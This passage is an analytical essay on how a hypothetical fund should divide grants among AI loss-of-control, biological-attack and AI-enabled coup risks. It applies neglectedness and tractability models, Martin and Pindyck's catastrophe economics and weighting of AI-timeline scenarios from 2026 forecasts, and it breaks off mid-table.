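Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applies this to the choice between risks. The value of a little more work on a risk is the probability of facing it multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. Under logarithmic returns that chance is proportional to $1/x$, where $x$ is the total effort the problem receives. So if the risks are equally tractable, marginal value is proportional to

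$$\frac{p}{x}.$$

For a grant too large to treat as marginal, the fund can calculate the total reduction in risk. If each doubling of spending removes a tenth of the present risk $p$, adding $y$ dollars to current spending of $x$ dollars lowers the risk by $0.1 \times p \times \log_2((x+y)/x)$.

| Risk | $p/x$ (points per $1 million) | Doublings that $10 million buys | Percentage points removed |
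|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Biological attack | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| AI-enabled coup | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |

The fund does the most good by working on coups, the smallest risk, by a factor of more than four. The calculation doesn't assume that coups are easier to reduce or worse if they happen. The fund does more good by working on them only because so few people have done so.

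The advantage of funding work on coups shrinks as spending on it grows. Once that spending reaches 30 million dollars, $p/x$ falls to 0.10, the same as for biological attacks. The fund can't reach that point alone, but two funds of its size could, and several funds that made the same calculation without coordinating could easily spend past it. From 30 million onwards, the two smaller risks should share new money until spending on coups reaches 60 million and spending on biological attacks reaches 80 million. Loss of control should receive more money only after the two smaller risks have received 90 million dollars of new money in total.

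At that point total spending is 200, 80 and 60 million dollars, in the proportions 10 to 4 to 3. These are the proportions of the risks themselves, and the match isn't a coincidence. Suppose someone could divide the whole budget $X$ from the beginning. The best division leaves no gain from moving a dollar from one risk to another, so $p_i/x_i$ must be the same for all of them. Therefore

$$x_i = X \cdot \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

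Ideal total spending on each risk is proportional to its size. Of the 250 million dollars in the example, about 147 million should go to loss of control, 59 million to biological attacks and 44 million to coups. Loss of control should get the largest share, about 59%, but it already has 80% of the total, so the next dollar shouldn't go to it.

This rule applies to everyone's total spending, and it assumes that returns are logarithmic and the risks equally tractable. A single funder who divides its own money in those proportions does not correct for existing imbalances in what others spend. Cotton-Barratt's essay on fields reaches a similar rule from different assumptions. It conjectures that people who know the benefits of solving several problems, but not how difficult they are, do best to work on all of them in proportion to those benefits.

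The calculation needs the broad definition of $x$ in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, which counts all the relevant effort that people will devote to the problem before they need the solution, including effort that hasn't started yet. The table uses current spending, which is correct only if nobody else adds much later. If governments were about to raise other people's spending on preventing coups from 10 million to 100 million dollars, $p/x$ for coups would fall to 0.03, below the figure for loss of control. The two figures would be equal at 60 million dollars. A fund that counts only charitable grants could also underestimate current effort, by leaving out safety work that AI companies do for commercial reasons or security work inside an army.

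### If loss of control is more tractable

The comparison so far assumes that all three risks are equally tractable, which there are reasons to doubt. Someone might argue that loss of control is partly a technical problem that enough good researchers could solve, while preventing coups depends on institutions that the people in power would have to accept. Suppose this makes loss of control five times as tractable, so that each doubling removes half of the risk instead of a tenth. The fund's 10 million dollars would then reduce the risk of loss of control by 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.30 for coups, which reverses their order.

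Even then the fund shouldn't spend everything on loss of control. The first dollar still reduces risk more when spent on coups (3/10 = 0.30) than on loss of control (5 × 10/200 = 0.25). But returns on coups diminish quickly, since each million is a large addition to a small field. The best split is about 2.5 million dollars for coups and 7.5 million for loss of control, which removes 0.36 percentage points of risk in total. This is only a tiny improvement over spending it all on loss of control, and the costs of running two programmes could well cancel it.

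Putting the whole grant into loss of control would beat putting it all into coups only if loss of control were more than 4.3 times as tractable. Above a factor of six, every dollar should go to loss of control. If most problems fall within a hundredfold range, factors like these are possible, and the fund has little data to rule them out. The proportional rule changes too, because ideal spending now depends on risk multiplied by tractability. Of the 250 million dollars, loss of control should have about 219 million, biological attacks 18 million and coups 13 million. Biological attacks, which already have 40 million, become the most overfunded of the three.

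At equal tractability, coups are the better target because their field is a twentieth the size of the field working on loss of control, while the risk is about a third as large. This does not make small, neglected risks the best targets in general. A 0.1% risk that received 10 million dollars would have a $p/x$ of 0.01, lower than anything in the table.

### Where logarithmic returns fail

A reply to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* describes the logarithmic model as "essentially an ignorance prior", an assumption to use until one knows something better. Its example is the COVID vaccine. When the virus appeared, nobody had spent anything on developing or distributing a vaccine, but it was obvious that going from 1 million to 2 million dollars would achieve almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for doses for billions of people. Going from 100 billion to 200 billion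 could make a real difference. People knew roughly how much spending was needed, so uncertainty about that threshold couldn't smooth the curve of expected returns.

The same thing could happen to the fund. Suppose that auditing models for secret loyalties requires a shared laboratory costing 30 million dollars, and that nothing cheaper works. Raising spending on coup prevention from 10 to 20 million would then not reduce the risk unless another donor supplied the rest. The fund should look for a partner before it commits the money, or spend it on something else. A known funding threshold can also favour the largest risk, for example if a promising project on loss of control needs only another 5 million to finish.

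Some work has roughly constant returns. The essay's example is a large pile of rubbish, where twice as much money removes about twice as much until none is left. Neglectedness is then irrelevant, and the fund only has to estimate how much of the risk a dollar removes. If a dollar removes the same share of any risk, it does the most good when spent on the largest one, so the opening argument for targeting loss of control relied on an unstated assumption of constant returns. Stockpiling masks may have constant returns over some range, but research into an unsolved problem usually doesn't.

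Returns can also fall between these cases, diminishing less steeply than a logarithm. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counts the leading contributors to scientific fields. In mature fields their number grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors, and in young fields with the square root of that total. It is unclear how well such a count measures progress, but the square-root curve may apply to the fund's three fields, since all of them are young. If progress on every risk followed the same square-root curve, ideal spending would be proportional to $p^2$. The 250 million dollars would then divide into 200, 32 and 18 million, which is very close to what people already spend. The next 10 million would still do the most good if spent on coups, but only about an eighth more than if spent on loss of control, instead of four times as much. The fund's conclusion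 therefore depends much more on the shape of the curve than the first table suggests.

Past failure can also be informative. Suppose that all three problems cost at most 1 billion dollars to solve, and that none has been solved yet. Spending on loss of control has already covered most of the plausible range, so each remaining doubling is more likely to solve the problem. With 200 million dollars already spent on loss of control, each further doubling has a 43% chance of success, compared with 15% for coups. The fund's 10 million dollars would reduce the risk from loss of control by 0.30 points, from biological attacks by 0.28 and from coups by 0.45. This again narrows the gap without closing it. However, the result depends heavily on the upper limit, and some problems have no solution at any price. Cotton-Barratt also considers a distribution without an upper limit, the Pareto distribution,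 in which a doubling is equally likely to succeed however much people have already spent.

Low spending on a problem can be an opportunity, but it can also be a sign that the problem is hard to make progress on. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack the problem, even though a solution would have been worth any amount of money. Extra money can't help much in a field like that. Another reply to the essay describes a failed search for grants to make on adapting to extreme heat, where there seemed to be no organisations to fund. Before acting on the 0.30 in the table, the fund should name the people who would do the work on coups and describe what they would do with twice the money.

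### When humanity has to survive every risk

Adding up reductions in separate risks treats a percentage point as equally valuable wherever it comes from. That is slightly wrong if each catastrophe would be final. To have a good future, humanity has to escape all of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of doing so is the product

$$S = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3) = 0.90 \times 0.96 \times 0.97,$$

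or about 83.8%. Lowering $p_i$ by a small amount $d$ multiplies this chance by $1 + d/(1-p_i)$. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* derives the rule that follows: people should choose the risk for which $d/(1-p_i)$ is highest, and not the one for which $d$ is highest.

Removing a percentage point of risk from one catastrophe helps only if neither of the other two happens. The chance of that is 86% (0.90 × 0.96) when the point comes off coup risk and 93% when it comes off loss of control. A point off loss of control, the largest risk, is therefore worth about 8% more than a point off coup risk, because the dangers that remain are smaller. In terms of survival, the fund's 10 million dollars would add 0.07 percentage points if spent on loss of control, 0.11 on biological attacks and 0.26 on coups, which leaves the order of the three unchanged.

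The correction grows quickly with the size of the largest risk. If the chance of loss of control were 50%, reducing it by one percentage point would be worth nearly twice as much as reducing the chance of a coup by one point. In the essay's example, the AI risk is 90% and the biological risk is 10%, so a one-point reduction in AI risk is worth nine times as much as a one-point reduction in biological risk. Someone that pessimistic about AI has a good reason to work on it even if they could reduce other risks several times faster.

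For the fund, the correction matters most when combined with the larger $p$. At current spending and tractability, loss of control is a better target than coups only if its probability exceeds about 43% using simple addition, or about 31% using the survival product. Some insiders' estimates reported in the press are above both thresholds, while the median AI researcher's estimate is well below them. So people who disagree about the size of the risk can correctly choose different targets, even if they agree about everything else.

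Independence is a strong assumption. A commenter on the essay observes that many uncertainties affect several risks at once, such as how well humanity could recover after a collapse. If coups would only happen in worlds where AI systems were also going to escape control, preventing coups alone would save nothing. If no two of the catastrophes could happen in the same future, their probabilities would simply add up, and reducing any of them by a point would be worth the same. The fund's risks probably fall somewhere between these extremes, so the 8% is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. The 8% is also small compared with the uncertainty in the probabilities themselves.

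### Benefits that add and costs that multiply

A different kind of interaction arises when preventing catastrophes is expensive enough to make society noticeably poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society facing several catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert all of them, even when the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. It may also be wrong to start with the catastrophe that would be best to avert if society averted only one.

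The model measures damage, benefits and costs in terms of consumption, broadly the goods and services that people enjoy. A catastrophe permanently reduces consumption by some fraction. The benefit of averting it is society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption that people would give up forever to remove the danger. The cost is the permanent tax on consumption needed to avert it.

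The model also depends on how much worse a loss is for people who are already poor. Economists call this relative risk aversion and write it as $\eta$. When $\eta$ is 1, wellbeing grows with the logarithm of consumption, so halving someone's consumption does the same harm whether they are rich or poor. This logarithm is unrelated to logarithmic returns to effort. When $\eta$ is 2, wellbeing is $-1/C$, where $C$ is consumption. A fall in consumption from 1 to 0.5 then reduces wellbeing by one unit, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces it by two.

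Martin and Pindyck's introductory example has two catastrophes, each certain to halve future consumption, with $\eta$ at 2. If only one threatened, society would pay up to 33% of its consumption to avert it. When both threaten, it would pay up to 40% to avert either one alone, because the other will leave people poorer and a further loss would hurt them more. It would pay up to 60% to avert both, which is less than the 80% that the two separate amounts add up to. Suppose that averting each one costs 35%. Each looks worth averting, since 40 is more than 35. But after society has paid to avert one, averting the other is worth only 33% of what is left and still costs 35%, so society should avert one and accept the other.

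For any number of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck convert the willingness to pay $w_i$ and the tax $\tau_i$ into units of wellbeing:

$$B_i = (1-w_i)^{1-\eta} - 1, \qquad K_i = (1-\tau_i)^{1-\eta} - 1.$$

The benefits $B_i$ of averting several catastrophes add up. The costs multiply, because each tax takes a fraction of what the others have left. The best set of catastrophes to avert, $S$, is the one with the highest value of

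$$V = \frac{1 + \sum_{i \in S} B_i}{\prod_{i \in S} (1 + K_i)}.$$

They illustrate this with one large catastrophe and two identical smaller ones. Averting the large one has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. Averting each smaller one has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. With $\eta$ at 2, these costs correspond to taxes of a third of consumption for the large catastrophe and a fifth for each smaller one.

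| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.6 / 1.25 | 1.28 |
| The large one | 2 / 1.5 | 1.33 |
| The large one and one smaller | 2.6 / (1.5 × 1.25) | 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 / (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 1.37 |
| Both smaller | 2.2 / (1.25 × 1.25) | 1.41 |

A government that could avert only one of the three catastrophes should choose the large one. If it started there and kept adding others as long as the value rose, it would add one of the smaller catastrophes and stop at a value of 1.39. It would miss the best option, which is to avert the two smaller catastrophes but not the large one. Averting all three would cost 57% of consumption, compared with 36% for the two smaller ones.

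Under the formula, once society has decided to avert some catastrophes, another is worth averting only if its ratio of benefit to cost is greater than 1 plus the benefits of averting those already chosen. If both smaller catastrophes have been chosen, the large one needs a ratio above 2.2. Its ratio is 2, so it is not worth averting as well.

Many small catastrophes can also raise the benefit needed to justify averting a large one. Suppose $\eta$ is 4 and there are many small dangers, each worth 1% of consumption to avert and costing 0.5%. Under Martin and Pindyck's formula, averting a large catastrophe at a cost of 5% of consumption would then have to be worth about 8.7% to be justified, instead of just over 5%.

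Martin and Pindyck also apply their model to seven real dangers, using rough figures they call speculative. With risk aversion ($\eta$) at 2, society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With $\eta$ at 4, climate joins the list, while storms and bioterrorism drop out, even though averting bioterrorism would be worth 7.9% of consumption and cost only 3%. The list changes because, in the model, a climate catastrophe is rare but severe, and higher risk aversion gives more weight to severe losses. The list's dependence on $\eta$ seems a good reason not to read it as advice about which dangers to ignore.

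### Limits of the economic model

The strange results arise only when the projects are large relative to the economy, individually or together, and risk aversion ($\eta$) is above 1, the logarithmic case. When $\eta$ is exactly 1, the ordinary rule applies, and society should avert every catastrophe for which the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck regard values from 2 to 5 as normal in finance and macroeconomics, so the condition on risk aversion is easier to meet than the one on size.

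If both costs and benefits changed the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, each project could be judged on its own and the ordinary rule would apply again. Martin and Pindyck think that assumption is less reasonable in general. It may be more relevant to AI, because if a government slowed AI development, part of the cost would be lost growth.

A more serious limit for existential risk is that the model describes losses of consumption rather than deaths. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction*, name this as the problem with their earlier paper, which converts deaths into consumption by a rough multiple, so that a 1% chance of dying counts as a loss of at least 5% of consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, treat deaths more carefully and find that society should be willing to pay more than 10% of its annual consumption to avert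 major pandemics. Part of that value comes from the separate threat of economic disasters, so the value of averting one catastrophe still depends on the others when catastrophes kill people.

The model still doesn't cover extinction. The estimates rely on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. That value doesn't measure what a person would pay to avoid certain death, let alone what humanity's survival is worth. Catastrophes in the main model can also happen repeatedly, each time leaving society poorer.

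That difference reverses the effect of other dangers. In Martin and Pindyck's model, other threats make averting a catastrophe more valuable because they will leave people poorer and less able to bear it, whereas in the survival product they make averting it less valuable because they may destroy the future the work was meant to protect. A government trying to prevent both recessions and extinction would need to assess the two separately before comparing them.

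### What applies to a fund and what applies to a government

The fund can ignore the multiplication of costs because even the total spending in the example, 250 million dollars, is only about 0.00025% of a world economy of 100 trillion dollars a year. But the fund should estimate the value of its work given the current state of the world, including what governments already do. If a government programme removes most of the danger from epidemics, the fund shouldn't value another project on the assumption that those epidemics will still happen.

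The comparison of $p/x$ does apply to the fund, which has to take other people's spending largely as given. With the invented figures and equal tractability, its money should go to reducing the risk of coups, provided it can find competent people to do this work. The 8% survival correction is too small to change this. The correction is worth calculating for anyone, including a government, who thinks that one of the risks is above about 30%.

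Unlike the fund, a government that supplies most of the money for all three risks can change the total spent on each. It should therefore aim for the proportional division, adjusted for tractability, and may be right to spend most of its budget on loss of control in the same year that the fund spends nothing on it. While its programmes are cheap and remove only a little risk, it can judge them one at a time. If it considers measures that would cost several per cent of national consumption, or protect a large part of it, it should compare whole packages, because a measure that is worth its cost alone may not be once the others are in place.

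## Weighing scenarios in which powerful AI comes soon or late

The fund has so far assigned each catastrophe a single probability of happening this century, without estimating when it would happen. But a grant that would help a great deal if AI systems took over AI research in 2028 might achieve little if that happened in 2040, and one suited to 2040 might produce results too late to help in 2028.

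The usual rule is to weight each scenario by its probability multiplied by one's leverage in it. Leverage is the expected effect of one's effort if that scenario turns out to be the real one. If scenario $t$ has probability $p_t$ and a grant has leverage $L_t$ in it, the grant is worth

$$\sum_t p_t L_t.$$

Suppose the staff are comparing two ways to spend the 10 million dollars on loss of control. One grant would pay experienced researchers to start immediately. The other would train new researchers, who would be ready in about two years. The staff guess when AI research will be fully automated, and how many percentage points of risk each grant would remove in each case.

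| Full automation of AI research | Probability | Experienced researchers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2029 to 2036 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| After 2036 | 25% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Weighted total | | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The first grant is slightly better, and its total matches the 0.07 points the staff expected when they compared the three risks. More than two-fifths of that total comes from the earliest scenario, although that scenario has only a one-in-four probability.

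### Forecasts in November 2026

Published probabilities are easier to find than published estimates of leverage, but forecasters often predict the timing of different events. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

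These forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, and their estimates have moved quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an easier milestone, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November, Eli Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to a comment of his quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

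The main reason for the November change was a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR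 found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Other forecasts are later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). At the slow end, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 2050 in a survey from April and May. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, explains that the panel's definition requires AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so the prediction would be hard to score a year later.

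Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from these definitions, since a system could be a superb AI researcher and still do other office work badly or expensively. The panel also answered six months before METR published its report. The rest of the gap seems to come from disagreement about the evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data about work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. It also finds that the gap between OpenAI's internal data and the fast forecasts widened between June and October. But the article uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied.

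Forecasters' track records are a reason to put some weight on the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short record, though, and someone who predicts the next year of progress well may still misjudge when AI will be able to replace every researcher.

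The staff's estimate of a 25% chance of full automation before 2029 is low compared with the November forecasts. Even *Quickly, There's No Time*, which disagrees with Lifland and colleagues, gives a probability not far below 50% for a superhuman researcher in 2027 alone. If the staff raised their estimate to 50% and lowered the other two probabilities to 35% and 15%, the grant for experienced researchers would be worth more than twice the training grant.

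### Two models from 2015

Cotton-Barratt modelled the choice between early and late scenarios in the same essay that supplied the fund's $p/x$. He called the problem of making AI safe "soon" ($S$) if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years, and "later" ($L$) if it arrived 20 to 70 years ahead. His direct model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. The value of a little extra work on one problem relative to the other is then

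$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of facing the problem, and $n$ is how relevant today's work will be to it. Cotton-Barratt calls $n$ nearsightedness, because people see more clearly what will help in the near future. The total past and future work on the problem is $r$. The formula divides by it because it corresponds to the $x$ in $p/x$.

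The growth model makes nearly the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If the total grows exponentially, someone who raises it by 1% today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, that 1% is equally valuable whenever people need the solution. A unit of work therefore does most for the problem on which people have done least so far, in proportion to its probability. If $h$ is the work done up to now,

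$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)}.$$

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| $p(S)/p(L)$ | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| $n(S)/n(L)$ | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| $r(L)/r(S)$ | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| $h(L)/h(S)$ | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early problem is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable.

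Cotton-Barratt expected the true value to fall between the two models' estimates, since he built the models to err in different directions. The direct model leaves out the possibility that a good paper now will attract more researchers later. The growth model assumes that interest keeps growing until the solution is needed, which favors the later problem.

The inputs are weaker than the structure. Eight people at one institute estimated the probabilities after discussing them together, and only five estimated each of the other ratios. Combining the lowest estimates in the direct model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. In the growth model the range is 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He only weakly recommended working more on early scenarios. He was more confident that an unusually good opportunity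 to work on either early or late scenarios could beat an ordinary opportunity to work on the other.

Using a single best guess for $r$ can also understate the case for early work. Suppose the early problem is equally likely to receive 10 or 100 units of work. The average is 55, but extra work is worth ten times as much in the first case as in the second. The expected value of extra work is therefore the same as if the total were certain to be about 18. This makes a field that might stay neglected a better target than the expected amount of work on it suggests.

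Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would neglect early scenarios if they had no model to guide them. People prefer to work on dangers that are close and concrete, which might draw them to early scenarios. But they also hate to look foolish, and someone who spent 20 years preparing for an early arrival would probably seem to have wasted the time. He thought the fear of looking foolish was probably the stronger effect.

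### The 20-year window in late 2026

Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ran until 2035, so more than half of it has passed. In 2015 he wrote that almost everyone thought a later arrival much more likely. The median ratio of 0.22 implies about an 18% chance of "soon" and 82% of "later", ignoring the possibility of neither. The fund's staff put about 75% on dates up to 2036 and 25% on later ones, a ratio of 3. With that ratio and the other medians unchanged, the direct model gives 45 and the growth model gives 9, so both now favour early scenarios.

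This doesn't help the fund much, because 2027 and 2035 both count as "soon". Cotton-Barratt set his cut-off where strategies might naturally diverge, and he invited readers to move it. A cut-off around 2029 would probably be more useful today, because the fund can't train many people or found many organisations before then.

Moving the dividing line to 2029 changes every ratio. With the staff's original figures, the probability ratio becomes 25 to 75, or 0.33. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts past growth in the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. If work on AI safety grew at that rate, the total amount of work would be about two to six times as large after eight more years. With the nearsightedness ratio kept at 1.5, the direct model gives a ratio of between 1.1 and 3 in favour of scenarios before 2029.

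If people have done equal amounts of work on both problems so far, the growth model gives 0.33, which favours the later scenarios by a factor of three. The two models therefore disagree, as they did in 2015. The fund would do better to ask whether a particular grant will attract further work than to choose between the models in general.

### Forethought's scenarios for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Both models assume that success is equally valuable whenever it comes. Forethought's January 2026 note drops that assumption and compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

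In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like today's, and one of today's leading American companies very likely develops the first transformative AI. Progress afterwards is rapid, governments have invested little in safety, and people who want to reduce the risk have more money than they can spend well in time. In the 2035 scenario, companies and governments have had years to get used to AI, and China has a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

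Forethought then separates two ways to improve the long-term future. Takeover impact comes from reducing the risk of AI takeover:

$$\text{takeover impact} = \Delta P \times V,$$

where $\Delta P$ is the increase in the chance of avoiding takeover and $V$ is the default value of a future without one. Trajectory impact comes from making that future better, for example by preventing a coup:

$$\text{trajectory impact} = \Delta V \times P,$$

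where $P$ is the default chance of avoiding takeover. On this scale, 0 is the value of a future under AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. For example, if a grant lowers takeover risk by one percentage point and $V$ is 0.27, it gains 0.0027. If $V$ is only 0.14, the same reduction in risk is worth about half as much.

### The value of a future without takeover

Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated $V$ for the three dates. They assumed that most of the value comes from the chance of a near-best future, and they multiplied together the chances of avoiding several kinds of failure. Each probability in the table is conditional on no takeover and on the conditions listed above it. Mia's estimate comes first.

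| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and reach good compromises between values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
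| Published value of $V$ | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Will's values are far lower than Mia's, mostly because he thinks that few people's values would lead to a near-best future even after careful reflection. For the choice between dates, only the ratios matter. By Mia's estimates a future without takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, and by Will's 54% more. Someone who could remove one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 scenario should therefore aim at 2027 only if they could remove more than about 1.3 or 1.5 points there. Aiming at 2045 over 2035 would require a reduction 58% to 93% larger. (Mia's factors for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower the 93% to about 75%.)

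The 2027 scenario loses value mainly because a sudden advance makes it easier for a few people to seize power. In the 2045 scenario, the main loss comes from China being more likely to lead, which both authors expect to make extreme concentration of power more likely. A reader who expected Chinese and American leadership to turn out equally well would mark the 2045 scenario down much less.

These thresholds cover only leverage, and the rule also requires the fund to multiply by probability. If the staff thought the 2027 scenario half as likely as the 2035 one, work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce risk by 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as work aimed at 2035 to be justified. If they accepted the November forecasts and thought the 2027 scenario twice as likely, a smaller reduction in that scenario than in the 2035 one would be enough.

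The authors trust the general idea more than their figures. They call many of the inputs "illegible guesses", and they began the exercise expecting the future to be worth more the later AI arrived. They now think a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily put 2027 first. For example, if Mia raised her estimate for good enough values in 2027 from 57% to 65%, her estimate for 2035, her threshold would fall from 29% to about 15%.

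### Direct workers, funders and people improving the future

Forethought expects people to be able to reduce takeover risk more in early scenarios, but doesn't think this holds equally for everyone. Later scenarios leave more time to invest money, train researchers and start large projects. They may also include a long period when funders can hire controlled AI workers of human ability, which would make it much easier to spend a large budget well. But governments and other donors will probably have taken up the problem by then, and there may be less risk left to remove.

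Researchers and policy experts who already know the field and can start immediately should probably aim at short timelines, because according to the note, the early advantage for them could plausibly exceed 29% or 54%. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because short timelines leave them with too few people and projects to pay for. The note's argument about funders concerns tens of billions of dollars, so the fund in the example is an exception. With only $10 million, it could probably find researchers who are ready to work now.

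People working to improve the future beyond preventing AI takeover should tentatively focus on scenarios in which powerful AI arrives around 2045. Their work matters only if takeover is avoided, which Forethought thinks is more likely if AI comes later. Slower progress gives institutions time to react and makes it more practical to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Forethought concedes that present systems may be unusually safe because they learn so much about human values from human text. It is also unsure whether people will have more or less power to improve the future if AI comes later, since they may know more but have less influence over whoever builds it.

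This last recommendation is doubtful for the fund's work on coups. Mia estimates that the United States gains a decisive lead in 85%, 55% and 35% of cases in the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios, and that a coup then follows in 22%, 10% and 7% of those cases. The chance of an American coup is therefore about 19%, 5.5% and 2.5% respectively. The total risk of extreme concentration of power stays roughly level only because the danger from a Chinese lead grows as the danger from an American lead shrinks. Mia's figures are much higher than the fund's invented 3%, but the argument here depends on how the risk changes between scenarios. If the fund pays to audit American models for secret loyalties, most of its leverage is probably in the early scenario, even though Forethought classes coup prevention as trajectory work.

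The advice for direct workers has also changed as time has passed. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when the note appeared, but only about 13 months away by November 2026. A project that takes 18 months would now finish too late to help in that scenario, however skilled its staff. By the time new evidence makes an early scenario more probable, people may have less time to influence it.

### Whether work for one date helps at another

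One reply to Forethought is that work aimed at short timelines may transfer better to long timelines than the reverse. Learning how to monitor the AI systems of 2027 will probably be of some use if the critical systems come in 2035, but a ten-year programme designed for the systems of 2035 will have little to offer in 2027. Forethought partly agrees, since it expects direct work on early scenarios to build a research community that can later turn to other problems.

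Suppose that a project for the early scenario achieves one unit of good there and half a unit in the late scenario. A project for the late scenario achieves one unit there and a tenth of a unit in the early one. If the chance of the early scenario is $p$, the first project is better when

$$p + 0.5(1-p) > (1-p) + 0.1p,$$

which is true when $p$ is above 36%. With equal transfer in both directions it would have to be above 50%. Better transfer can therefore justify working on the less likely scenario, but in this example it can't do so when the early scenario is very unlikely.

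Some kinds of work transfer better than others. The fund's audit methods might still be useful if different companies took the lead, but an agreement with one company would be useless if a competitor or a government project overtook it. Detailed plans that rely on current techniques may also become outdated quickly. Forethought points out that some work for late scenarios can't wait. It takes many years to build a community of AI safety researchers in China or for a candidate for state office to reach national politics, so people who spend those years on work for short timelines can't make up the lost time later.

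Nobody seems to have measured transfer by following past projects, so the asymmetry is a matter of judgement. A table like the fund's already includes it, so adding it separately would count it twice. The 0.04 points that experienced researchers remove in the latest scenario include whatever transfers from work they do now.

### Leverage weights from 2026

An essay from Multiplier, which the EA Forum republished in 2026, gives a more definite argument for early scenarios, based on when important decisions will be made rather than when AI will gain particular abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated roughly a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. But he thought many of the most important decisions would come later, since people who survive the first dangers will still have to decide how to use AI.

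The essay takes his rough division of importance between four periods, triples the weight of worlds before 2029 and divides the weight of those after 2036 by three. It then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
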